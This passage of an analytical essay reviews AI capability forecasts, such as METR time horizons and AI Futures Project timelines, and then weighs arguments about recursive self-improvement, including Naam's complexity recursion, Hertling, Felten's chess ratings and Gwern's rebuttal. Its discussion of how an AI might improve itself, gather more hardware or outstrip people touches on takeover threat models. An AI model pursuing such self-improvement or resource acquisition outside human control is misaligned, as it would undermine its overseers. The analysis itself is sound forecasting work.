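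Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026 she expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. The next month, she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March she guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. The horizon of a working week that METR found in November is above her first forecast and below her second, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

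The individual horizons are uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 was about three to twelve hours. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A consistent error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

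A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains. Models have already made both jumps, so this doesn't count against the recent trend, but the early part of the trend is a poor guide to how quickly models make harder gains.

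### Why an infinite horizon would not be enough

Even if time horizons keep doubling, a long horizon would not by itself show that AI had reached human level. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. A model that succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite time horizon, even though it failed 40% of one-minute tasks.

The horizon could also become infinite because of the way long tasks are structured. Cotra points out that most big software projects are made up of many smaller ones, so hardly any project is a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour long. If that were completely true, AI agents that could reliably complete two-week tasks could divide a project of any size among themselves, and the horizon would shoot up without any new ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up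 a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

Most importantly, the horizon applies only to the kind of task that METR measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, horizons are about twenty times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. Even an AI with an infinite horizon on programming tasks might still be unable to replace a bookkeeper.

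The models did badly on the tasks in the November update that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody has a similar way to check whether a research direction was worth choosing, at least not until years later.

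### From task length to dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to forecast dates from such trends. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Faster growth in METR's time horizons was one of the main reasons.

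By August the group trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, meaning programmers worked twice as fast. Because an uplift of 1 means no speedup, he tracked uplift minus 1, which he thought was doubling every five months. An Automated Coder would need an uplift of about 20, so uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which again points to the middle of 2028.

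The forecast dates moved much earlier in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, a higher bar than human-level AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. By comparison, experts on the LEAP panel gave a median of 2050 that spring, even assuming that AGI arrives this century.

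The biggest reason for the jump was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI is speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance to so large a speed-up by November. That is a good reason to expect earlier dates, but also a reason to put only limited trust in the model's new dates, since they could move by years again after the next surprise.

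Still, forecasters who expected fast progress have lately done better than those who didn't. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

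### How close current systems are

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most benchmarks to testing for human-level AI. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. That is a large gain for one year, but the best system still fails on most of the projects.

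AI has far surpassed nearly all professional mathematicians. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A month later, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was proved with AI. This happened more than twenty years earlier than AI Impacts forecast in 2023.

Yet the same generation of models still gets some questions wrong that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues collected 544 of these in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. An employer would care about the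 lower figure, because somebody would have to check all of a model's work if it were unreliable on one simple task in seven.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI saw internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

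By the definition used here, human-level AI does not yet exist, and the sceptics are right that benchmark scores exaggerate how close it is. But even a large gap may add little delay when progress is exponential. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's slowest rate of one doubling every 196 days, real work would trail the benchmarks by less than three years. Naam's more serious point is that the gap has been growing, which would mean that performance on real work is doubling more slowly than performance on benchmarks. Redwood Research found a much smaller gap that didn't seem to be growing rapidly. Even if Naam is right, performance on real work would have to double very slowly to delay human-level AI past 2100.

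### A forecast below 1%

One of the lowest published estimates comes from Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023). They require AI that can do almost any valuable task, physical work included, for no more than a person costs. They list ten things that must all happen by 2043 and give each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Probability |
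|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

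The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Most of them look moderate, and several look generous, but multiplying them magnifies any shared pessimism. Halving every doubt, so that 60% becomes 80% and 16% becomes 58%, raises the product to 12%, thirty times as high.

Success at one step also makes others more likely. In a world where researchers already have the algorithms and AI learns faster than people, AI could help to design cheaper chips and better robots. The later probabilities should reflect this, but it is hard to imagine such a world properly while filling in a table. The 16% for running costs lowers the total the most, and it may already look too low. Cotra describes today's software agents as much cheaper than people, although a system that could do everything might need far more computing power.

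Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate covers only the twenty years to 2043, so it isn't a forecast for 2100. A recession or a war that delays AI past 2043 could easily be over by 2060. Someone could accept all ten of their numbers and still think human-level AI is likely this century.

### Naam's reasons for expecting delay

In a 2014 post, Naam gave four reasons why digital minds would take longer than enthusiasts thought. He meant minds that were "sentient, self-aware, self-motivated" and could reason at or above the human level. Sentience, the capacity to feel, has no agreed test. Human-level AI needs only reasoning, which can be judged by what a system can do.

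Naam's first objection was that nobody knew how to build such a mind, and that decades of theories had produced nothing resembling sentience. This is still a fair complaint about sentience, but researchers found a method that worked for reasoning before they had a theory of why. They trained very large neural networks to predict text, then rewarded them for solving problems with checkable answers. Naam's objection still applies to good judgment, because nobody knows whether some extension of this method will produce it.

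Naam also saw no commercial reason to build a sentient machine, because nobody wants a car that has its own opinions about where to go or expects to be paid more. But he expected plenty of demand for an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions, and he argued that it could be "all artifice", with no feelings behind it. He was right about what customers would want. The AI Futures Project's April update puts sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. But the product customers wanted turned out to need more and more general reasoning, so there has been a very strong commercial incentive to make AI more intelligent, whether or not it is sentient.

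His ethical worry was that a sentient AI would raise questions no investor wants to face, such as whether switching it off is murder. So far, developers have kept building AI systems without settling whether those systems feel anything. Development could still be delayed if many people came to believe that they do.

The last reason concerned the brain. Naam described an IBM simulation of 1.6 billion neurons, about as many as a cat has, that ran 600 times slower than real time. He estimated that, on hardware trends alone, a computer could simulate a whole human brain in real time by roughly 2035 to 2040. But the simulated neurons were crude. They had no receptors for drugs to act on, and the model left out glial cells, which also play a part in thinking. He noted that a single amoeba can hunt and remember where it found food, which a simulated neuron cannot do.

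These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon copy a particular person's brain into a computer. They matter much less for AI that doesn't copy a brain, and no leading system copies one. They could still affect a forecast like Cotra's, which uses the brain to estimate how much computing power AI needs. If real neurons do a thousand times as much computation as she assumed, and AI has to match them, the requirement grows by ten doublings. At the rates in the simplified version of her model, that would delay human-level AI by about eight years.

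## Ramez Naam's argument from computational complexity

Naam would expect a machine more intelligent than any person to improve itself slowly, even if someone built it tomorrow, because he thinks the difficulty of designing minds grows faster than the designers' ability. His case against a sudden intelligence explosion therefore doesn't depend on human-level AI being far away.

Naam objects to Vinge's picture of each mind building a smarter one in less time, until the rounds last less than a second. He argues that this overlooks how steeply the difficulty of interesting problems grows, and his main example is chemistry. To model a molecule exactly, a computer has to solve the Schrödinger equation, which describes how the molecule's electrons behave. The work grows so fast that nobody does this for systems with more than a few electrons, and chemists use approximations instead. With the fastest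 approximations, the work grows as the square of the system's size, but these are also the least accurate. An AI that took similar shortcuts when redesigning itself might get the design wrong.

He then suggests, by analogy, that designing a mind is at least as hard. In a follow-up post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, which Gwern quotes at length, he says the difficulty might grow with the square or cube of the intelligence you want, or even exponentially, as it does for exact models of quantum systems.

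Chemistry is weak evidence for this. A chemist can count the atoms in a molecule, but a mind has no obvious equivalent. Designing something also doesn't require simulating it exactly. Naam himself says, when discussing copying brains into computers, that engineers model bridges and cars quite accurately without simulating every molecule in them.

Naam gave another example in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky about how quickly AI could improve itself. Drug development has been slowing down exponentially even as computers improve, a trend known as Eroom's Law ("Moore" spelled backwards). This example covers a whole research field, so it is more relevant to whether AI research gets harder. But drug companies also have to test their products on people, which takes years however fast the computers are.

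### Each mind builds the next

Naam gives his argument in words and a few percentages. It is easier to test when written as a recursion, a rule for calculating the intelligence of each mind from that of the one before it.

Let "intelligence" mean the ability to do AI research, so that a mind of intelligence 2 does twice as much research in a year as a mind of intelligence 1. Suppose a mind of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2 in one round of work. Suppose also that building a mind of intelligence I takes work proportional to I^k, where k is the difficulty exponent. If k is 2, building a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work.

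A mind of intelligence 1 can do 2^k units of work in a round, because that is what a mind of intelligence 2 costs. A mind of intelligence I can do I times as much. With that much work, it can build a mind of intelligence

2 × I^(1/k)

When k is 2, each mind's intelligence is therefore twice the square root of its designer's:

| Round | Designer's intelligence | Work it can do | Intelligence of the new mind | Gain |
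|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 3 | 2.83 | 11.3 | 3.36 | 19% |
| 4 | 3.36 | 13.5 | 3.67 | 9% |
| 5 | 3.67 | 14.7 | 3.83 | 4% |

The series approaches 4 and never passes it. A mind of intelligence 4 can do 16 units of work in a round, exactly the amount needed to build another mind of the same intelligence.

Counting doublings gives the ceiling for other values of k. The first round produces one doubling. In every later round, taking the k-th root divides the number of doublings so far by k, and multiplying by 2 adds one more. The total is 1 + 1/k after the second round, 1 + 1/k + 1/k² after the third, and so on. If k is above 1, this sum approaches k/(k − 1), so the ceiling is 2 to the power k/(k − 1).

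| Difficulty exponent k | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | about 1 million | none |
| 1.1 | 18 | 659 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.83 |

Naam is right that the gains shrink whenever k is above 1, but they can still add up to a great deal. With k at 1.1, self-improvement would eventually multiply the ability to do AI research by about two thousand, and with k at 1.01 the limit is a 31-digit number. Naam's conclusion therefore depends on k being well above 1, and he offers no measurement of k.

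Naam sometimes argues as if the alternative to levelling off were infinite intelligence. In the debate he objected that a true singularity is "a divide-by-zero moment", and that being twice as smart as a human doesn't let you make yourself infinitely smart. Dvorsky replied that nobody expects infinity, only a quick rise to a value that is "pretty damned high". A ceiling of 2,048 would be consistent with both positions.

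### Baumbart's chart

Paul Baumbart, a reader of the blog, used a spreadsheet to chart how intelligence would grow under several assumptions about difficulty. He used the same definition of intelligence and the same starting point, a mind of intelligence 1 that can create a mind of intelligence 2. His curves flattened out unless difficulty grew linearly or very nearly linearly. Naam made the chart the centre of his follow-up post.

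The lowest line on the chart shows exponential difficulty, where building a mind of intelligence I takes work proportional to e^I. Each new mind then has an intelligence of 2 plus the natural logarithm of its designer's intelligence. Starting from 2, intelligence rises to 2.69, 2.99 and 3.10, and levels off at about 3.15.

This is slightly above the ceiling for k = 3, even though exponential growth eventually overtakes a cube. Going from intelligence 1 to 2 multiplies the work by 8 if difficulty grows as a cube, but by only 2.72 if it grows as e^I. The exponential becomes steeper only at around intelligence 3, where the series has nearly stopped. You can therefore infer little about the ceiling from the fact that a problem is "exponentially hard" unless you also know how much harder the next few steps are.

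Naam says the curves include any better hardware that the AI designs for itself, but not the hardware improvements that would have happened without its help. This works if a mind's "intelligence" covers everything that makes it good at AI research, including its chips. In that case k has to describe how hard it is to improve all of those things, not just the algorithms.

### From 70% to a doubling

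Two versions of Naam's original post are in circulation, with different numbers. In the version from early 2014, he imagined that designing intelligence is an N squared problem and that a team had built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. He wrote that this AI could design a new one "only 70% as intelligent as itself". In the revised version, the AI designs one that is 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain is 19%, and all the gains together never exceed a doubling.

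Both versions use the square root of 2, about 1.41. The 70% appears to come from assuming that a designer of intelligence 1 can build only another mind of intelligence 1. A designer of intelligence 2 could then build a mind of intelligence 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But Naam had just said that a team of intelligence 1 built an AI of intelligence 2. From that starting point, the AI builds a mind of intelligence 2.83. The 40% and 19% are the second and third gains in the table for k = 2, and the "overall doubling" is the rise from 2 to 4.

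The correction weakens the argument. In the original version, the best design the AI can produce is worse than itself, so it can't improve itself at all. That result is absurd because, as Gwern points out, the AI could copy itself. In the revised version, the AI does improve itself, but by smaller and smaller steps.

Naam's unit of intelligence is a team. If the team has 1,000 equally productive researchers, an AI at the ceiling of 4 does as much research as 4,000 of them, which is far above human level.

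Naam doesn't think a real AI would start anywhere near the team's level. He argues that the first AI smarter than a person would still fall far short of the combined abilities of everyone who made it possible, including the people who developed the chips and the metals they are made from. He puts their number in the tens or hundreds of thousands. He thinks employers might want to hire such an AI, but it wouldn't take over the world.

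This is a sensible point about the first such AI, but it fits badly with the recursion. An AI equal to one of the 1,000 researchers has an intelligence of 0.001. With k at 2, it would build a mind of intelligence 0.063, equal to 63 researchers. The next two minds would equal about 500 and 1,400 researchers, so the third mind built would surpass the whole team. By the same formula, any one of the human researchers could build a mind equal to 63 researchers alone, which nobody believes. The formula might describe small steps from the team's level, but it can't hold for one person.

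### What the ceiling depends on

In the recursion, each mind has a fixed amount of hardware and time, and must design its successor from scratch.

The assumption of fixed hardware matters a lot, because the ceiling depends on hardware as well as on how hard minds are to design. If every mind had twice as much hardware, and could therefore do twice as much work in a round, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 8 with k at 2, and from 2,048 to about 2 million with k at 1.1. Gwern restates Naam's result as holding "for a fixed amount of computation", and objects that an AI could get more.

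If each mind can take as long as it needs, the ceiling disappears. When k is 2, a mind of intelligence 2 needs two rounds to build a mind of intelligence 4, which needs four rounds to build a mind of 8, which needs eight rounds to build a mind of 16. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so intelligence grows linearly. In general, each doubling takes 2^(k − 1) times as long as the last. When k is 1.1, that is only 7% longer, and when k is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

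This calculation supports Naam's argument better than the ceiling does. With k above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, which is the opposite of an intelligence explosion. His conclusion therefore holds without any ceiling, as long as the designers get no extra hardware or other help.

Fixing the time per round also rules out the most extreme form of Vinge's runaway, whatever the value of k. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date if the rounds never get shorter. Even when k is 1, the case Naam treats as a takeoff, intelligence only grows exponentially, doubling once a round. If each round takes five years, twenty doublings take a century.

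The least realistic assumption is that each mind designs the next from scratch. A developer starting a new model already has the code, data and experimental results from the last one. If each mind could build on its designer's work, the series for k = 2 would begin 2, 3.46, 5.08 and grow without limit.

### Corporations that design their own tools

Naam's other argument does not depend on any assumption about k. He says that corporations already have "vastly greater than human intelligence" and work hard at making themselves more intelligent, yet none has undergone an intelligence explosion.

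Naam's favourite example is the chip maker Intel. By his account, it uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors and better software for designing them. The new chips run the new software, which helps to design the next chips. This loop has contributed to Moore's Law, the trend for the power of computers to double about every 18 months. Naam finds this impressive, but the time between doublings stayed roughly constant, when in a runaway it would have shrunk.

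Intel used its products to make better ones for decades, and progress didn't accelerate. This is good evidence against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

But it is awkward for Naam's other argument. Moore's Law held for about fifty years, or 33 doublings, while the recursion with k = 2 allows only two. Chip makers exceeded that limit because they built on their earlier designs and kept adding researchers. The need for more researchers supports Naam's belief that progress gets harder, since a fixed number would presumably have progressed more and more slowly. But it also shows that an industry can keep a steady pace for half a century by adding more effort.

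The Intel analogy is a weaker guide to what would happen if AI did all the research, because faster chips never made Intel's engineers think faster. Suppose a new chip takes 100 weeks to design, with computers working for 20 of them and engineers for the other 80. Doubling the computers' speed saves 10 weeks, and no speedup can save more than 20. Now suppose AI does the engineers' work and runs on the same chips. The first doubling in speed cuts the design time from 100 weeks to 50, and the next cuts it to 25. People's thinking speed would no longer limit the design work, though the whole cycle wouldn't shrink as quickly because someone still has to build the factory and make the chips.

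Calling a corporation a superhuman mind also stretches the term. A firm with ten thousand engineers can finish projects that no individual could, but it can't make one of them understand a problem ten thousand times as fast. It also can't copy its best engineer, and it loses expertise whenever someone retires. Intel is therefore a fair model of a period when AI helps human researchers, but a poor one once AI has replaced them.

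### Hertling's reply

William Hertling replied soon after Naam's two posts appeared. He agrees that there will be no hard takeoff and adds his own reason, that testing improvements takes too long. He imagines a first human-level AI that needs 10,000 computers to run and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes 10 hours of training, an hour of assessment and another hour of checks that nothing else has got worse. The AI can't test its ideas in parallel, because each test needs all 10,000 computers, so a single round of improvements takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years.

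Hertling disagrees with Naam about what happens after the first AI is built. Naam takes comfort from that AI being less capable than all the people who built it, but Hertling points out that software can be copied. He gives the example of chess, which has perhaps a few thousand very strong human players, while millions of computers can run a program that beats them all. If computing power keeps doubling every 18 months, an AI that once needed 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and just one after twenty. Alternatively, a single AI could run 10,000 times faster. Hertling concludes that people would then share the planet with a civilisation of fast artificial minds, even without an intelligence explosion.

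This is a strong answer to Naam's point about the team, because that point holds only while AI is rare and expensive. The timing is less certain, because the 10,000-fold improvement would take 33 years if computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years instead.

Cheaper computing also undermines Hertling's argument about testing, though he doesn't seem to notice this. The round that takes 1.4 years at first would take five days on hardware 100 times as powerful, and a little over an hour on hardware 10,000 times as powerful. Later AI systems might be larger and use up some of that gain. Even so, slow testing is a better argument against a takeoff within weeks of the first human-level AI than against one twenty years later. Developers can also save time from the start by trying out ideas on small models and fully testing only the best.

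### Felten and the chess ratings

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, reached a conclusion similar to Naam's in a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he says that he knows of no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to become infinite, and that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

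In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the second claim. He wrote that the human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and eventually 1%, which is faster than exponential growth. He accepted that this can't continue for ever, but thought most people would call it a singularity if growth rates rose much above today's. His example shows that growth has accelerated before, though over thousands of years.

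Felten's main argument, in the second CITP post, comes from computer chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to take 64% of the game points between them. The ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten argues that if designing machines works the same way, a huge increase in a machine's intelligence would make it only slightly better at designing the next one.

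He expresses this by making the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Suppose a machine of intelligence 2 gains one unit a year, and each doubling of its intelligence adds one unit to that yearly gain. It then gains two units a year at intelligence 4 and ten at 1,024. Doubling from 2 to 4 takes about 16 months, while doubling from 1,024 to 2,048 takes about 97 years. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly in proportion to T log T, which Felten calls "barely more than linear".

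Unlike Naam's recursion, this growth has no ceiling, because each improvement adds to the machine that already exists. Progress doesn't run away in either model, because both assume diminishing returns. Felten acknowledges that nobody can know for sure whether designing machines resembles chess, but he finds it "very plausible" and thinks that believers in an explosion have the burden of explaining why it doesn't. That is reasonable against someone as confident as Good, but anyone who wants to rule out an explosion also has a burden of proof.

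Some readers objected that the same progress in chess looks exponential on a different scale. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted this but still thought Elo was the natural choice for chess, since the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. When a commenter replied that we have only a ranking of players and that any numbers attached to it are arbitrary, Felten called this "arguably correct for chess".

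This concession damages his argument, because chess is his main evidence that exponential inputs produce linear results. The choice of scale also affects how impressive those results seem. At the historical rate of about 50 rating points a year, a program gains 500 points in ten years, enough to score about 95% against its older self. Baumbart's definition of intelligence as the ability to do AI research avoids much of the problem, since a mind of intelligence 2 does twice as much research as a mind of intelligence 1, but chess ratings can't be used to estimate how hard it is to build such a mind.

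Felten also expected chess programs to stop improving soon because they were already close to perfect play, which no player can improve on. If a program makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and a game lasts 50 moves, it makes about one mistake every two games. It should at least draw the games without mistakes, so it takes at least 25% of the points even against a perfect opponent. That puts it within about 200 rating points of a perfect player. Felten cites research by Ken Regan suggesting that a perfect player would be rated about 3,600, when the best programs were rated about 3,400 to 3,500. Designing AI may have a limit too, but nobody has made a comparable estimate of how far away it is.

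## Gwern Branwen's reply, premise by premise

Even if Naam is right that each round of self-improvement gains less than the one before, it matters a great deal where the gains run out. The AI might level off as a slightly better assistant, or it might end up running most of the economy. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that complexity theory gives us no reason to expect the modest outcome.

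### An argument in eight steps

Critics who appeal to complexity usually leave most of their reasoning unstated. Gwern fills in the gaps and gets an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to do belong to difficult complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Such tasks are solvable only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others can.
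4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little long-run difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.
8. So intelligent AI will have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks each of the first five is questionable or false. The argument depends on all five, so it fails if any one is false.

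These steps concern what a clever agent can get done in the world. None of them involves an AI that builds a better AI, which was Naam's subject. Gwern discusses self-improvement along the way but spends most of the essay arguing against a broader claim than Naam's.

### Solving hard problems anyway

The travelling salesman problem shows how misleading the label "NP-hard" can be. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, which a computer that checks a billion trips a second gets through almost instantly. The same computer would need nearly two years for twenty cities and about ten million years for twenty-five. Yet, as Gwern notes, mathematicians have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. Their programs avoid checking most routes by proving that whole groups of them are too long.

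By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. On a 10,000-kilometre trip, that is less than five extra kilometres. Removing the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computing, and a delivery company has little reason to pay for it.

Randomness can help too. One standard test for prime numbers wrongly passes a number that isn't prime at most one time in four. If you run it twenty times with fresh random choices, the chance that such a number passes every time is less than one in a trillion. Gwern points out that a few repetitions of such a method can make an error less likely than a hardware fault caused by a cosmic ray.

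Knowing what kind of input to expect also helps. Sorting a million arbitrary items by comparing them in pairs takes about 20 million comparisons. If the items are people to be sorted by age, a computer can put each person in the pile for their age in a single pass. Many hard logic problems are also much easier in practice than in the worst case. Gwern cites a program that solved planning problems with more than a million variables, although the worst cases of that size would be hopeless.

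People can also change the problem. If a warehouse robot navigates poorly, its owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. Spies who can't break a code can hack the laptop used to type the message. Gwern lists many such methods from the documents Edward Snowden leaked about the US National Security Agency, and concludes that the mathematics of a code is often among the least important factors in a system's security.

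Computers have also made progress on protein folding, one of Naam's own examples of a hard problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a typical chain has far too many possible shapes for a computer to try them all. *Introductory Notes* (2026), an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, describes how the AI program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes from data instead. AlphaFold's developers released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. The general problem may still be just as hard, but natural proteins are an easier special case because evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably.

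Some problems have no such workaround. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the useful forecast by only about ten days. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who writes that beyond a certain time the future becomes "too misty to compute" and takes this as a limit on intelligence itself. Gwern's answer is to control whatever we can't predict. The idea comes from a talk John von Neumann gave about the weather around 1950, but nobody can steer a hurricane yet.

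But people also have trouble predicting the future, so an AI that can predict only ten days ahead still has an advantage over people who can predict only five. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a later essay that shares Gwern's view of complexity theory, makes a similar point about codes. Its author expects that even a superintelligence couldn't break some codes, but doubts that this would protect anyone from it.

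Naam warned that an AI using approximations to redesign itself might get the answer wrong, and a commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* objected that such errors accumulate. If a plan has 50 steps and each is 99% reliable, the plan works only about 61% of the time. But an AI could test each step before starting the next, as engineers do. AI developers already manage without exact solutions. Training deep neural networks is on Gwern's own list of hard problems, and developers stop when they have a good network instead of looking for the best possible one.

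Gwern therefore makes a very strong case against the claim that hard problems can be solved only when they are small. But the argument doesn't establish how quickly the work needed to find a better design grows, because even a problem that allows shortcuts can get harder at every step.

### Faster computers and more of them

Complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ enormously in what they can do. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots could defeat humanity without being able to solve every NP problem quickly. They would "merely need to be smarter than us" and have better rules of thumb than evolution gave us.

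Gwern argues that well-written code and specialised chips can speed up computation by several factors of ten, enough for an agent to solve problems that are much more than "slightly" larger. The critics are right that if a problem is exponential and has no shortcut, even a much faster machine can solve only slightly larger versions of it. But most of the difficulty curves Naam discusses are quadratic or cubic, and Gwern's point holds for those.

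Gwern's quantum computer example illustrates a way around a complexity barrier rather than a constant-factor improvement. A quantum computer with a few hundred quantum bits might handle chemistry that ordinary computers can't, but it would do so by changing how the work grows with the size of the molecule. Its individual operations are slower than those of an ordinary chip.

The hardware argument matters more for Naam, because his AI has a fixed amount of hardware. Gwern asks how intelligent an AI could be if it couldn't get off a single computer, and notes that technology companies already control millions of processor cores. In Naam's recursion, keeping the rounds the same length takes twice as much hardware for every doubling of intelligence if the difficulty exponent is 2, and four times as much if it is 3. A millionfold increase in hardware would therefore allow a millionfold increase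 in the ability to do AI research with an exponent of 2 and a thousandfold increase with an exponent of 3, both of which would take the AI far past Naam's ceiling.

But someone has to obtain the extra hardware. An AI that starts on a small cluster might spread quickly to computers that already exist. One that already uses a large share of the world's chips would have to wait for new factories, which take years to build. So extra hardware is a good answer to Naam's claim that progress reaches a limit, but it gives little reason to expect a takeoff within weeks.

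### Small advantages in chess and business

Gwern's best example of a small advantage with a large effect comes from chess. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, reached a peak rating of about 2,882. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358 in 2016. From the gap of 476 points, the rating formula predicts Komodo's average score against Carlsen:

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) = 0.94

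Gwern treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game. To lose a five-game match, Komodo would have to lose at least three games. The chance of exactly three losses is 10 × 0.06³ × 0.94², or about 0.19%, and four or five losses add very little. Komodo would therefore win about 99.8% of matches.

A longer contest favours the stronger side even more. This table ignores draws:

| Chance of winning one game | Five-game match | 101-game match |
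|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 75% | 90% | more than 99.99% |
| 94% | 99.8% | practically 100% |

Gwern's calculation is slightly wrong because it leaves out draws, which count as half a win in chess ratings. Including them makes the example stronger. If Komodo won 88% of its games and drew the other 12%, it would still score 94%, but Carlsen would never win a match. He could tie a five-game match only by drawing every game, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

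Felten used the same ratings in his case against an explosion, writing for Princeton CITP that they rose in almost a straight line while computers and algorithms improved exponentially. At about 50 points a year, a program goes from being Carlsen's equal to winning 99.8% of matches against him in less than ten years. Felten is right that progress in chess never sped up, but people still went from being favourites to having almost no chance within a decade, as Gwern points out.

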